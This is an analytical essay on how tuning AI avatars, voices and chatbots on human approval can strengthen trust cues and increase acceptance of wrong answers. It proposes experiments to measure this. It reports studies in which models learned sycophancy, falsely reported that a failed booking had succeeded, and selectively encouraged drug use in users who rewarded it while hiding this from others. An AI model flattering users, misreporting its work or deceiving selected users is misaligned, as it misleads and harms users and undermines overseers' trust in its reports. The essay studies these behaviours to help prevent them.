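In a 2023 paper, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized a language model's answers to score well with the imitations. The scores from the imitations kept rising, while the scores from the stand-in rose and then fell. This pattern changed smoothly with the size of the imitation, so researchers could partly predict it.

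Over-optimization also affects image generators, and a drift penalty does not always prevent it. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) compares ways of tuning a generator to draw legible text. Three of the methods, including one with a drift penalty, visibly lowered image quality.

Over-optimization could eventually make an avatar's trust cues less effective. Suppose a reward model has learned that people usually prefer clips in which the avatar smiles, and it gives higher scores to ever broader smiles. The avatar would end up with a fixed grin that people find unsettling. Human judges would notice this, and the developer could stop training earlier.

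A bias in the judges themselves is harder to notice. If people mistake an attractive face for a better image, a reward model that perfectly predicts their votes will make the same mistake. Collecting more human votes on the finished avatar wouldn't reveal the problem, because those voters would probably share the bias.

### What happened when developers tuned text

Developers have more experience tuning text than avatars on people's approval. Sycophancy resembles a trust cue in that it can win approval without making an answer more reliable.

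The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

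OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no measurements of their separate effects. If its explanation is right, the case shows how important it is for the reward to include something that counteracts the drift. A separately tuned face may have no such safeguard. The rewards for likeness and synchronization limit how the face can change, but they don't penalize a warmer smile when the advice is wrong. Excessive warmth may also be harder to spot in a face than in text. Within days, users could quote ChatGPT's flattery to one another, which they can't do with a slightly warmer expression.

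In a more controlled study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to vote against the model when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It learned harmful behaviors like this within a few rounds of training.

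In another setting, the model played a therapist, and some simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from background information and encouraged their harmful behavior. It behaved normally with everyone else, which made the problem hard to detect.

The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of their feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. The result is most relevant to interactive avatars that remember their users and learn from their votes. Such an avatar might learn to look concerned only when talking to users who respond to concern. It is less relevant to a system like Avatar V, which HeyGen tunes on the choices of paid annotators.

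More recent work suggests that judges prefer agreement less strongly than these examples imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed three large collections of human choices between language model answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
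| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, judges preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. These rates correspond to correlations of roughly 0.3 and 0.1, and counting ties would lower them. The preference was also often strongest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. If judges' preference for trust cues is similar, the 0.43 in the example above is near the top of the plausible range.

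Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested using an AI model as the judge. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make such a judge favor sycophancy, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small language model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions that favored the opposite.

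After 10 training steps, models trained to hold values such as supportiveness and harmony wrongly agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained to hold the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points. Randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions, so the wording of the instructions matters.

The same mechanism could carry over to voices, though the size of the effect may differ. HeyGen already uses an automatic judge to tune its voice model for expressiveness. If the judge rates speech as more expressive when it sounds warm or confident, training could gradually strengthen those cues.

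In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied the effects of making language models warmer. They define warmth as how far a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, "signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability", which makes it a trust cue. They rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five language models to imitate the rewrites.

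The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed for most of the models, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Three models trained on cold, concise replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process probably did not cause the extra errors.

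In the lens model's terms, warmth had negative validity here, because the warmer version of a model was less accurate. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on anyone's approval, so their study can't show that approval makes models warmer. The loss of accuracy also doesn't carry over to a separately built face or voice. It could carry over to speech-to-speech models, but the study tested only text.

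Preference tuning doesn't reliably make models actually more trustworthy. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured its effect on truthfulness, privacy, toxicity, bias and ethics, and found that it often made models worse. So when a company tunes an avatar and the model behind it on approval, we can't assume that the two will improve together.

Companies could also tune for engagement, meaning how much people use a product, but there is less evidence on this. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, argues that short-term approval rewards affirmation at the expense of users' long-term interests. The concern is reasonable, but it is based on sycophancy research and reported incidents rather than an experiment on engagement. Many of the users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational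 AI* (2026) believe that companies make chatbots sycophantic on purpose to keep people engaged, but their suspicions are not evidence of what the companies intended.

### Reasons to expect less convergence

**Cloned avatars have to resemble someone.** As with Avatar V, votes for likeness keep a customer's own face from changing much. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics implies the same, since selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary among the candidates. But expression and delivery do vary. Companies also choose which actors to clone for their stock avatars, and may pick trustworthy-looking ones before any training begins.

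Tastes differ, and Broukhim and colleagues found that a single listener's ratings of spoken answers had a reliability of only 0.31. Pooled votes mostly reflect the judges' shared taste, but with personalization, each user's votes would shape her own avatar. OpenAI moved toward personalization after the GPT-4o update, saying that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and that it planned to offer several.

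**Too much of a trust cue looks false.** Ratings of Siehl and colleagues' talking characters leveled off at the trustworthy end, and some of Barrow and Moore's participants thought their robot's large eyes looked alien. Tuning stops broadening a smile once judges no longer prefer the broader version. This limits how exaggerated trust cues can become, but tuning could still bring every avatar to the level judges like best.

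**Brands want to be distinctive.** A bank doesn't want customers to confuse its avatar with a competitor's, but it can choose a distinctive age, accent, hairstyle or set of clothes and still keep the calm voice and slight smile. The exception is a company that wants to make a different impression, such as a fitness app that wants a commanding coach. It may prefer a face that people trust less, because faces that look more trustworthy usually look less dominant.

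**Disappointed users withdraw their approval**, but this helps only if they discover the mistake before they vote. The simulated users with the failed booking did not, and annotators who compare short clips never act on the advice. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should catch more mistakes.

Even then, disappointment mainly creates pressure to improve the answers rather than to make the face neutral. Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time and shows half its users a warm face and the other half a neutral one. Both groups get the same wrong answers. If they are equally disappointed, the warm face keeps whatever advantage it had. It loses that advantage only if people resent bad advice more when it comes from someone who seemed trustworthy.

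### One face or one effect

These objections mostly count against the idea that all avatars will come to look alike, and less against the idea that they will come to have the same effect on people. One bank's avatar might be a gray-haired man with a Scottish accent and another's a young woman with a Spanish one, and customers might still trust both more than they would have trusted the untuned versions.

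If tuning made avatars converge on one face, people would easily notice. To detect convergence in the avatars' effect on trust, researchers would have to measure how much people trust each avatar before and after tuning, since the effects could become more alike even as the avatars became more varied in appearance.

Personalization would make the effect even harder to detect. Suppose tuning on one user's votes makes her avatar seem 0.43 standard deviations more trustworthy to her. If her trust ratings correlate with another person's at 0.25, and only their shared taste carries over, the avatar would seem about 0.11 standard deviations more trustworthy to that person. A company could test thousands of personalized avatars on an outside panel and find almost no change, even though each user trusted her own avatar noticeably more.

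## What do trust cues do to reliance on an AI that is sometimes wrong?

If tuning makes avatars seem more trustworthy, people will probably accept more of the avatars' answers, both right and wrong. A trust rating can't show whether the benefit of accepting more right answers outweighs the harm of accepting more wrong ones, so researchers have to count how many of each people accept.

### Calibrated reliance

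Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on people who work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, since an operator may trust a machine but be too busy to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, but people can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted the navigation system too much and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them.

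For a single answer, calibrated reliance means relying on a system more when it is more likely to be right. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Someone who accepts every answer from an accurate system will often do well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) doesn't count this as appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. They would accept the system's mistakes just as readily.

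Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so making the system better or worse would, in principle, change how much people trust it. In their example, a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse. The same is true of trust based on an avatar's face, so that trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent, although in that case the user may never regret it.

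### Discrimination and threshold

People accept wrong answers for two reasons. They may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, or they may be ready to accept almost anything. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The hit rate is the share of right answers that a user accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Then:

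discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

threshold: *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. We can imagine each answer seems more or less plausible to the user, and she accepts those above her threshold. Right answers seem more plausible than wrong ones by *d*′ standard deviations on average. If *d*′ is 0, she accepts right and wrong answers equally often. She accepts answers readily if *c* is negative and reluctantly if it is positive.

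An avatar with a fixed face and manner looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong, so its direct effect can only be to shift the user's threshold for accepting answers. It may also have an indirect effect, because a user who trusts the avatar may check fewer answers and so miss more mistakes. Lee and See cite evidence that people monitor automation less when they trust it highly. A trust cue could therefore make users worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but a cue unrelated to accuracy has no obvious way to make them better at it.

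### When a warmer avatar does harm

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its users can't tell which answers are wrong. They accept 70% of its answers. The company then introduces a warmer avatar, and acceptance rises to 85% for right and wrong answers alike. The table shows the results per 1,000 answers.

| | Old avatar | Warmer avatar | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (out of 800) | 560 | 680 | +120 |
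| Wrong answers accepted (out of 200) | 140 | 170 | +30 |

With the warmer avatar, users accept four extra right answers for every extra wrong one, so it does net harm once accepting a wrong answer costs more than four times what accepting a right one saves. If a right answer saves a user $10 and a wrong one costs $20, the 120 extra right answers and 30 extra wrong ones leave users better off by 120 × $10 − 30 × $20 = $600. If a wrong answer costs $100, users lose $1,800.

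When users can't discriminate at all, the break-even ratio depends only on the AI's accuracy:

break-even ratio = accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

An AI that is right half the time gives one right answer for every wrong one. At 80% accuracy it gives 4, and at 95% it gives 19. A trust cue therefore becomes less dangerous as the model improves, and more dangerous if the company keeps the same face but switches to a cheaper, less accurate model.

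The same rise in acceptance does more harm when users can spot some mistakes. Suppose they accept 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, still 70% overall. If the warmer avatar lowers their threshold until they accept 85% overall, they will accept about 93% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they will accept 102 more right ones and 48 more wrong ones, so the break-even ratio falls from 4 to just over 2. The extra answers include more mistakes because they come from the 300 these users had rejected, of which 140 were wrong.

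### When people had trusted too little

A lower threshold for accepting advice helps people who reject too much good advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with someone's first judgment, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates suggest that people were poor at telling good advice from bad (*d*′ of about 0.43) and reluctant to take either (*c* of about 0.63).

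In one of the datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues point out that people could have done better by taking more of the AI's advice. A trustworthy face might have persuaded them to do that. But so might a statement that the AI is right 87% of the time, and the company would have to lower that figure if the AI got worse.

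People seem less reluctant to rely on an AI when they have no answer of their own. In several of the experiments below, participants faced questions that they mostly couldn't answer, and their final answers matched the AI's about 75% to 80% of the time. Users of an AI assistant are often in this position. The tenant with the scuffed wall, for example, asks about her deposit because she doesn't know the law. A warmer avatar is therefore more likely to increase over-reliance than to reduce under-reliance.

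### Warm and human-like chatbots

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured how a chatbot's warmth affects users when its answers are wrong. They asked 199 people six obscure questions. Each participant had either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave three right answers and three wrong ones. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people; the right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong one was a mosquito. Participants could look anything up before they answered.

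When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Warmth may have made them readier to agree in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the example above, lowering the threshold raised acceptance by 24 percentage points for wrong answers but only 13 points for right ones, because people were already accepting most of the right ones. An experiment can therefore find a clearer effect on wrong answers even if warmth only lowers the threshold.

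Giving participants the chance to check did not solve the problem. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked everything and others nothing, and whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Each question was worth only 10 pence, so people might check more when a mistake would cost them more.

Describing the AI as a companion had no such effect in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 604 people saw either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Many of them then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model that gave wrong answers to half of them. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to language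 models, but their answers matched the model's 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who saw no video. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the video could still have had a small effect.

When the model's explanation contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with its answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. They agreed with the consistent answers about as often as everyone else. So the video made people more sensitive to this flaw without making them distrust the model in general.

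The videos described language models in general, whereas Yazan and colleagues changed how the chatbot itself wrote, which may explain why warmth affected reliance and the companion video did not. People also see the wording of an answer as they decide whether to accept it. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) reviews studies in which first-person pronouns and emotive language made a model's output seem more credible and less risky. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that warmth and empathy predicted trust. Neither result shows how many wrong answers people accepted.

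### Spoken answers and visible advisers

The evidence on speech is more limited. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues, in which people found information more credible when it was presented as a conversation than as static text, such as a Wikipedia page, and had more trouble detecting inaccuracies. That suggests the conversational format made people worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate, as well as more willing to believe information in general. But a typed chat is also conversational, so the effect may not be specific to speech.

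Broukhim and colleagues compared the same answers in speech and in text, and listeners rated them higher than readers did. But they asked people how good each answer was, not whether they believed it. An experiment on reliance would need to give listeners and readers the same mix of right and wrong answers. Listeners might find contradictions harder to notice because they can't look back at an earlier sentence.

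In the most relevant study of visible advisers, by Van der Biest and colleagues, participants judging moving dots followed trustworthy-looking and untrustworthy-looking faces equally often. Because the study compared two kinds of face, it can't show how adding a face to a text assistant affects reliance. Older research on displays suggests that vivid images can increase reliance. Lee and See describe a target-detection study in which more realistic images led people to rely more on the system's cues, and another study in which pilots were more likely to follow advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures.

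### Longer answers, explanations and sources

A chatbot's text can also contain trust cues, and researchers have measured some of them more precisely than cues in faces or voices. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of language models' explanations and asked people to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The longest explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words. The shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

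Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at spotting mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word responses, and the data favored no difference between the two.

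Length may affect ratings slightly less when people hear an answer than when they read it. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, when an answer was one standard deviation longer, readers rated it 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale and listeners rated it 3.5 points higher.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared how explanations and links to sources affect reliance. The 308 participants answered hard yes-or-no style questions after seeing a model's answer, which was right half the time. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the model's, with *d*′ and *c* calculated from those percentages.

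| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | *d*′ | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two of the *d*′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. An explanation mainly lowered the threshold, since people agreed more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they improved discrimination.

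Sources can do this because they were usually accurate, so a wrong answer was likely to conflict with them. But people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. When the model was wrong, those who opened one still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.

Contradictions were another useful cue. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. If a model's explanations became more consistent without its answers becoming more accurate, people would lose this cue.

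### Does experience correct the first impression?

Users who keep discovering mistakes should come to trust the avatar less. In the research Lee and See reviewed, trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually once the machine worked again. People's worst experiences also affected their trust more than ordinary ones did. *Humanizing Machines* adds that human-like wording raises expectations, so a single failure can make users angrier. A charming avatar might therefore lose trust faster than a plain one when users find out it has misled them.

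Early impressions are still hard to undo. Lee and See report that trust holds up better when a machine starts out reliable and later declines than when it starts badly and improves. They also say that a small difference in initial trust can determine whether someone uses a system at all. People who never use it can't learn that it works, while those who trust it may stop checking and miss its occasional faults.

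How quickly users learn that an avatar is unreliable depends on how often they discover its mistakes. If the avatar is wrong 20% of the time and a user discovers every mistake, she has an 11% chance of getting through ten answers without finding one. If she discovers only one in ten of its mistakes, that chance rises to 82%, and it is still 36% after 50 answers. Until she finds a mistake, her experience gives her no reason to doubt the avatar.

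Feedback is quick when someone asks for directions or for computer code that she can run immediately. In other uses it comes late or is hard to interpret:

- **Medical advice.** Many patients recover after bad advice, and some get worse after good advice. In a 2024 study that Yazan and colleagues cite, people with access to an AI checked fewer facts when they answered medical questions, and did worse than people without one. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, built a hospital avatar that answers questions about hip replacement. Their participants rated their trust in it after watching videos, but a patient may have this operation only once, so she gets little chance to learn from the result.
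- **Financial advice.** Luck hides the quality of the advice for years. Suppose one portfolio earns 1 percentage point a year more than another on average, and the yearly gap varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. It would take about 96 years of results before a difference of that size was statistically significant. Meanwhile, manner may fill the gap. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse.
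- **One-off advice.** If the tenant misses the deadline for her letter because the assistant gave her the wrong date, she may learn that it makes mistakes. But the deposit is gone, and she may not rent again for years.

Even with good feedback, people mostly learn how accurate the system is overall. This helps them set a sensible threshold for accepting its answers, but they won't learn which answers to doubt unless the mistakes follow a pattern they can recognize.

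### Cues tied to the model's uncertainty

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers often contain some information about which of its answers are doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence scores based on these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

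Suppose again that an AI gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and that a user accepts 85% of the right ones. If plausibility follows a bell curve for both kinds of answer, a user with an AUC of 0.59 would also accept about 153 of the wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.75, she would accept about 107 wrong answers, or 46 fewer, while still accepting the same number of right ones.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether wording could pass this information on by having the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants saw these versions regardless of the model's real confidence, and they became more confident when the wording was more confident. A model that always sounded sure would therefore gain trust for all its answers, including the wrong ones.

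The researchers then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For all three models, people were now better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy. The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for them, so the size of the improvement may be different today.

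Better discrimination did not lead to better final answers. The multiple-choice questions were too hard for most participants, who had no other source of help and could only guess when they doubted the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning is useful only if the user can act on it, as the tenant could by calling an advice line before posting her letter.

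The cue can be nonverbal. Lee and See describe a signal-detection experiment in which the brightness of a display indicated how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the reliable sources. The hesitant voice described earlier could work the same way. But if an avatar hesitated a little on every answer, users would accept fewer answers, right or wrong, and be no better at spotting the wrong ones.

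## What should designers avoid and evaluators measure?

Developers routinely ask people which avatar looks more natural or which voice they prefer, but the answers can't show whether the preferred version leads people to accept more mistakes. One experiment could measure that directly, and another how much trust the tuning itself adds.

### A test that changes only the delivery

The evaluator starts with a few hundred questions that most people can't answer unaided, for example about tenancy law, medicines or pensions. An expert writes a right answer and a plausible wrong answer to each, similar in length and tone. Each participant then gets a mix of right and wrong answers in one of four versions:

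- text
- the same words in a plain voice
- the same words in a voice tuned on approval
- the same tuned voice with an avatar's face

Participants can look things up, as they could at home, and earn a bonus for every question they get right. The evaluator records whether they accept each answer and whether they check it first, and tells them afterwards which answers were wrong.

Because the wording is the same in every version, any difference in acceptance comes from the delivery. Comparing text with plain voice shows the effect of hearing an answer, comparing plain voice with tuned voice shows the effect of tuning the voice, and the last version shows what the face adds. A fifth version with an untuned face would separate the effect of tuning the face from the effect of having one.

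Differences in sound quality could distort the comparison between the plain and tuned voices. In the listening tests for *HeyGen Voice*, some trials paired a clean recording with a degraded copy to check that listeners were paying attention. In 87% of responses, listeners preferred the clean version as the narrator of an entire lesson, although the speaker was the same. The plain and tuned voices therefore need the same loudness, background noise and echo, or the test will partly measure recording quality.

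Some listeners should also get a transcript so they can reread a sentence, as readers can. If the product uses a speech-to-speech model, the evaluator can transcribe its replies and have a plain voice read them.

An outside body should choose the test questions, because a company could pick ones that suit its product. In Van der Biest and colleagues' study, participants could see the moving dots for themselves, and the adviser's face made no difference to them. A test that only asks questions people can answer by looking would probably make any avatar seem harmless.

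### How many people it takes

Suppose people accept 70% of the wrong answers in the plain voice, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 75% in the tuned voice. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of judgments she needs for each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

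Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Evaluators also need a similar number of separate judgments for the right answers.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but several judgments by one person aren't. Someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. If each person judges ten wrong answers, and any two judgments by the same person correlate at 0.1, the evaluator needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments. That comes to 2,375 judgments per version, which requires about 240 people, or about 950 people for all four versions. Paying each person $4 would cost about $3,800, much less than training an avatar.

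Participants could instead try all four versions on different questions. This would need fewer people, because each person's responses could be compared across versions. But it would draw their attention to the delivery, and users of a real product usually meet only one avatar.

Evaluators would need about 32,600 independent judgments per avatar version to detect a rise from 70% to 71% in how often people accept wrong answers. A rise that small could still matter, because an assistant that gives two million wrong answers a year would have 20,000 more of them accepted. A company with that many users could compare avatars in its live product, but it could not plant wrong answers there. It would have to check a sample of real answers afterwards and find out which ones people had acted on.

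### Turning the results into a decision

The results below are invented to illustrate a trust cue that shifts only the threshold for accepting answers, with *d*′ and *c* calculated as in the previous section.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Plain voice | 81% | 52% | 0.83 | −0.46 |
| Tuned voice | 85% | 58% | 0.83 | −0.62 |
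| Tuned voice with face | 88% | 63% | 0.84 | −0.75 |

People distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well in every version, but they accept more of both as the delivery gets richer. If the real system is right 80% of the time, people accept 64 more right answers and 26 more wrong ones per 1,000 with the full avatar than with text. The avatar does net harm if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The harm is probably below that threshold for film recommendations and far above it for drug doses.

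An avatar that instead helped people judge the answers might keep acceptance of right answers at 80% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 38%, which would raise *d*′ to 1.15. Evaluators could not distinguish the two cases from a single trust rating, which might even be higher for the more harmful avatar.

### Turning the tuning off and on

The other experiment tests the prediction that tuning on approval strengthens trust cues. HeyGen's voice model suits this test unusually well because the company stores the model's expressiveness tuning in an adapter whose strength can be set to zero. The evaluator generates the same script in the same voice at zero and full strength, plays each version to a separate group of listeners, and asks how trustworthy the speaker sounds.

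She has to keep the reference recording, the picture and both captions fixed, since a new caption could prompt a more confident delivery. She also needs several clips at each strength. HeyGen reports that separate generations from the same inputs can sound as if they came from different recordings, so with only one clip at each strength, a difference between clips might be due to chance.

HeyGen offers two ways to clone a voice. One continues the reference recording, including its room sound and delivery, which keeps the acoustics steady but may weaken the adapter's effect. The other creates a new delivery to suit the pictured scene, which is closer to how many customers would use the product but lets more things vary. Running the test both ways would show whether the choice affects the results.

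The evaluator needs about 390 listeners per setting (2 × 7.84 / 0.2²) to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the smallest clear effect on trust ratings in the experiments on agents' appearance. She should use dozens of speakers, since the adapter may raise trust in some voices more than in others. Testing the adapter at half strength would also help, because chance would be a less likely explanation if ratings rose from zero to half strength and again from half to full.

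A clear rise would show that tuning for expressiveness had also tuned for trust, although nobody asked the judges about trust. If there were no rise, that would count against the prediction, at least for this system and this kind of tuning. The test can't measure what the earlier tuning for intelligibility and likeness added. An outside evaluator would also need access to the strength setting to run it.

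### What existing benchmarks cover

Several public benchmarks test whether language models behave manipulatively or present themselves as human. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues released in 2025, uses 660 prompts to test for six patterns, including flattery, attempts to keep the user talking and bias toward the developer's products. Another 2025 benchmark, by Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, runs multi-turn conversations with simulated users and counts 14 human-like behaviors, such as claiming to have feelings or a personal history. INTIMA, from Hugging Face, tests how models respond to users who seek companionship.

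All three examine text, so they could catch a model that says it missed the user, but not a tone of voice that implies it. They can run automatically because another language model can grade the replies. A test of faces and voices needs human participants, or an automatic judge that researchers have checked against human judgments.

Voice developers already run large human tests, but they don't ask about trustworthiness. In HeyGen's listening tests, each question drew 1,225 ratings for every pair of systems. Adding a question on trustworthiness would cost little and would show which company's voice people trust more, but not whether that trust is warranted, because every system read the same scripts.

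### Trust ratings as a target or as a gauge

The simplest norm for designers is never to train an avatar to score well on perceived trustworthiness. Developers would have to change little to follow it, since none of the published systems described earlier is trained this way. But the norm gives weak protection on its own, because training an avatar to seem natural or attractive can also produce trust cues.

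By contrast, Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues conclude from their study of human and synthetic voices that developers need to optimize the acoustics of synthetic voices for trustworthiness, while addressing listeners' biases. They cite research suggesting that the right delivery depends on the setting. For instance, faster or higher-pitched speech can seem more credible in an emergency, while a slower, lower voice seems to suit health care. It is sensible to make a fire alarm's voice as convincing as possible, because its instruction to leave a building is usually right and ignoring it can be fatal.

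That argument depends on the system being accurate. The same acoustic recipe would make a bad medical assistant more convincing too.

Following the recommendation could also reward the bias that the researchers want to address. In the study, listeners from all three ethnic groups rated White speakers higher than Black or South Asian speakers. Only four voices represented each ethnicity, two human and two synthetic, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a developer who simply picked the highest-rated voice would probably pick one that sounded White.

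Trust ratings are still useful for measurement. People should accept the same answer equally often whether they hear it in a Nigerian accent or a southern English one, and developers need to measure whether they do. A developer could use the result to narrow the gap between accents without trying to raise average trust. But the ratings can become a target. A company that releases whichever version scores higher is selecting for trust, even if it never trains on the ratings.

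### Plain defaults

A simpler norm is to ship the plain version and let users turn up the expressiveness. This would take no extra training for HeyGen's voice model, because the base release already excludes the adapter, which is an optional control.

The main drawback of a flat default voice is that a company adopting it alone might lose users to competitors. Companies compete on users' preferences between voices. In a blind test inside HeyGen's own product, users who were cloning their voices chose HeyGen's version over ElevenLabs v4 in 62% of votes and over Cartesia Sonic 3.6 in 54%. Some users would also lose something, since a lively voice can make a long lesson easier to follow and a child in a hospital may find a warm one less frightening.

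Designers would also have to decide what counts as plain. Every voice has an apparent age, sex and accent, and even default settings can be persuasive. The Narakeet voices that Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues tested sounded more trustworthy on their default settings than people speaking in their natural tone. A default is plain only if a test like the one above shows that it adds little to acceptance.

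### Vocal confidence that follows measured confidence

Tying the voice's confidence to the model's measured confidence is the only norm considered here that makes the avatar more informative. Steyvers and colleagues' results with written answers suggest that people can use such a cue. Current systems would need changes to provide it.

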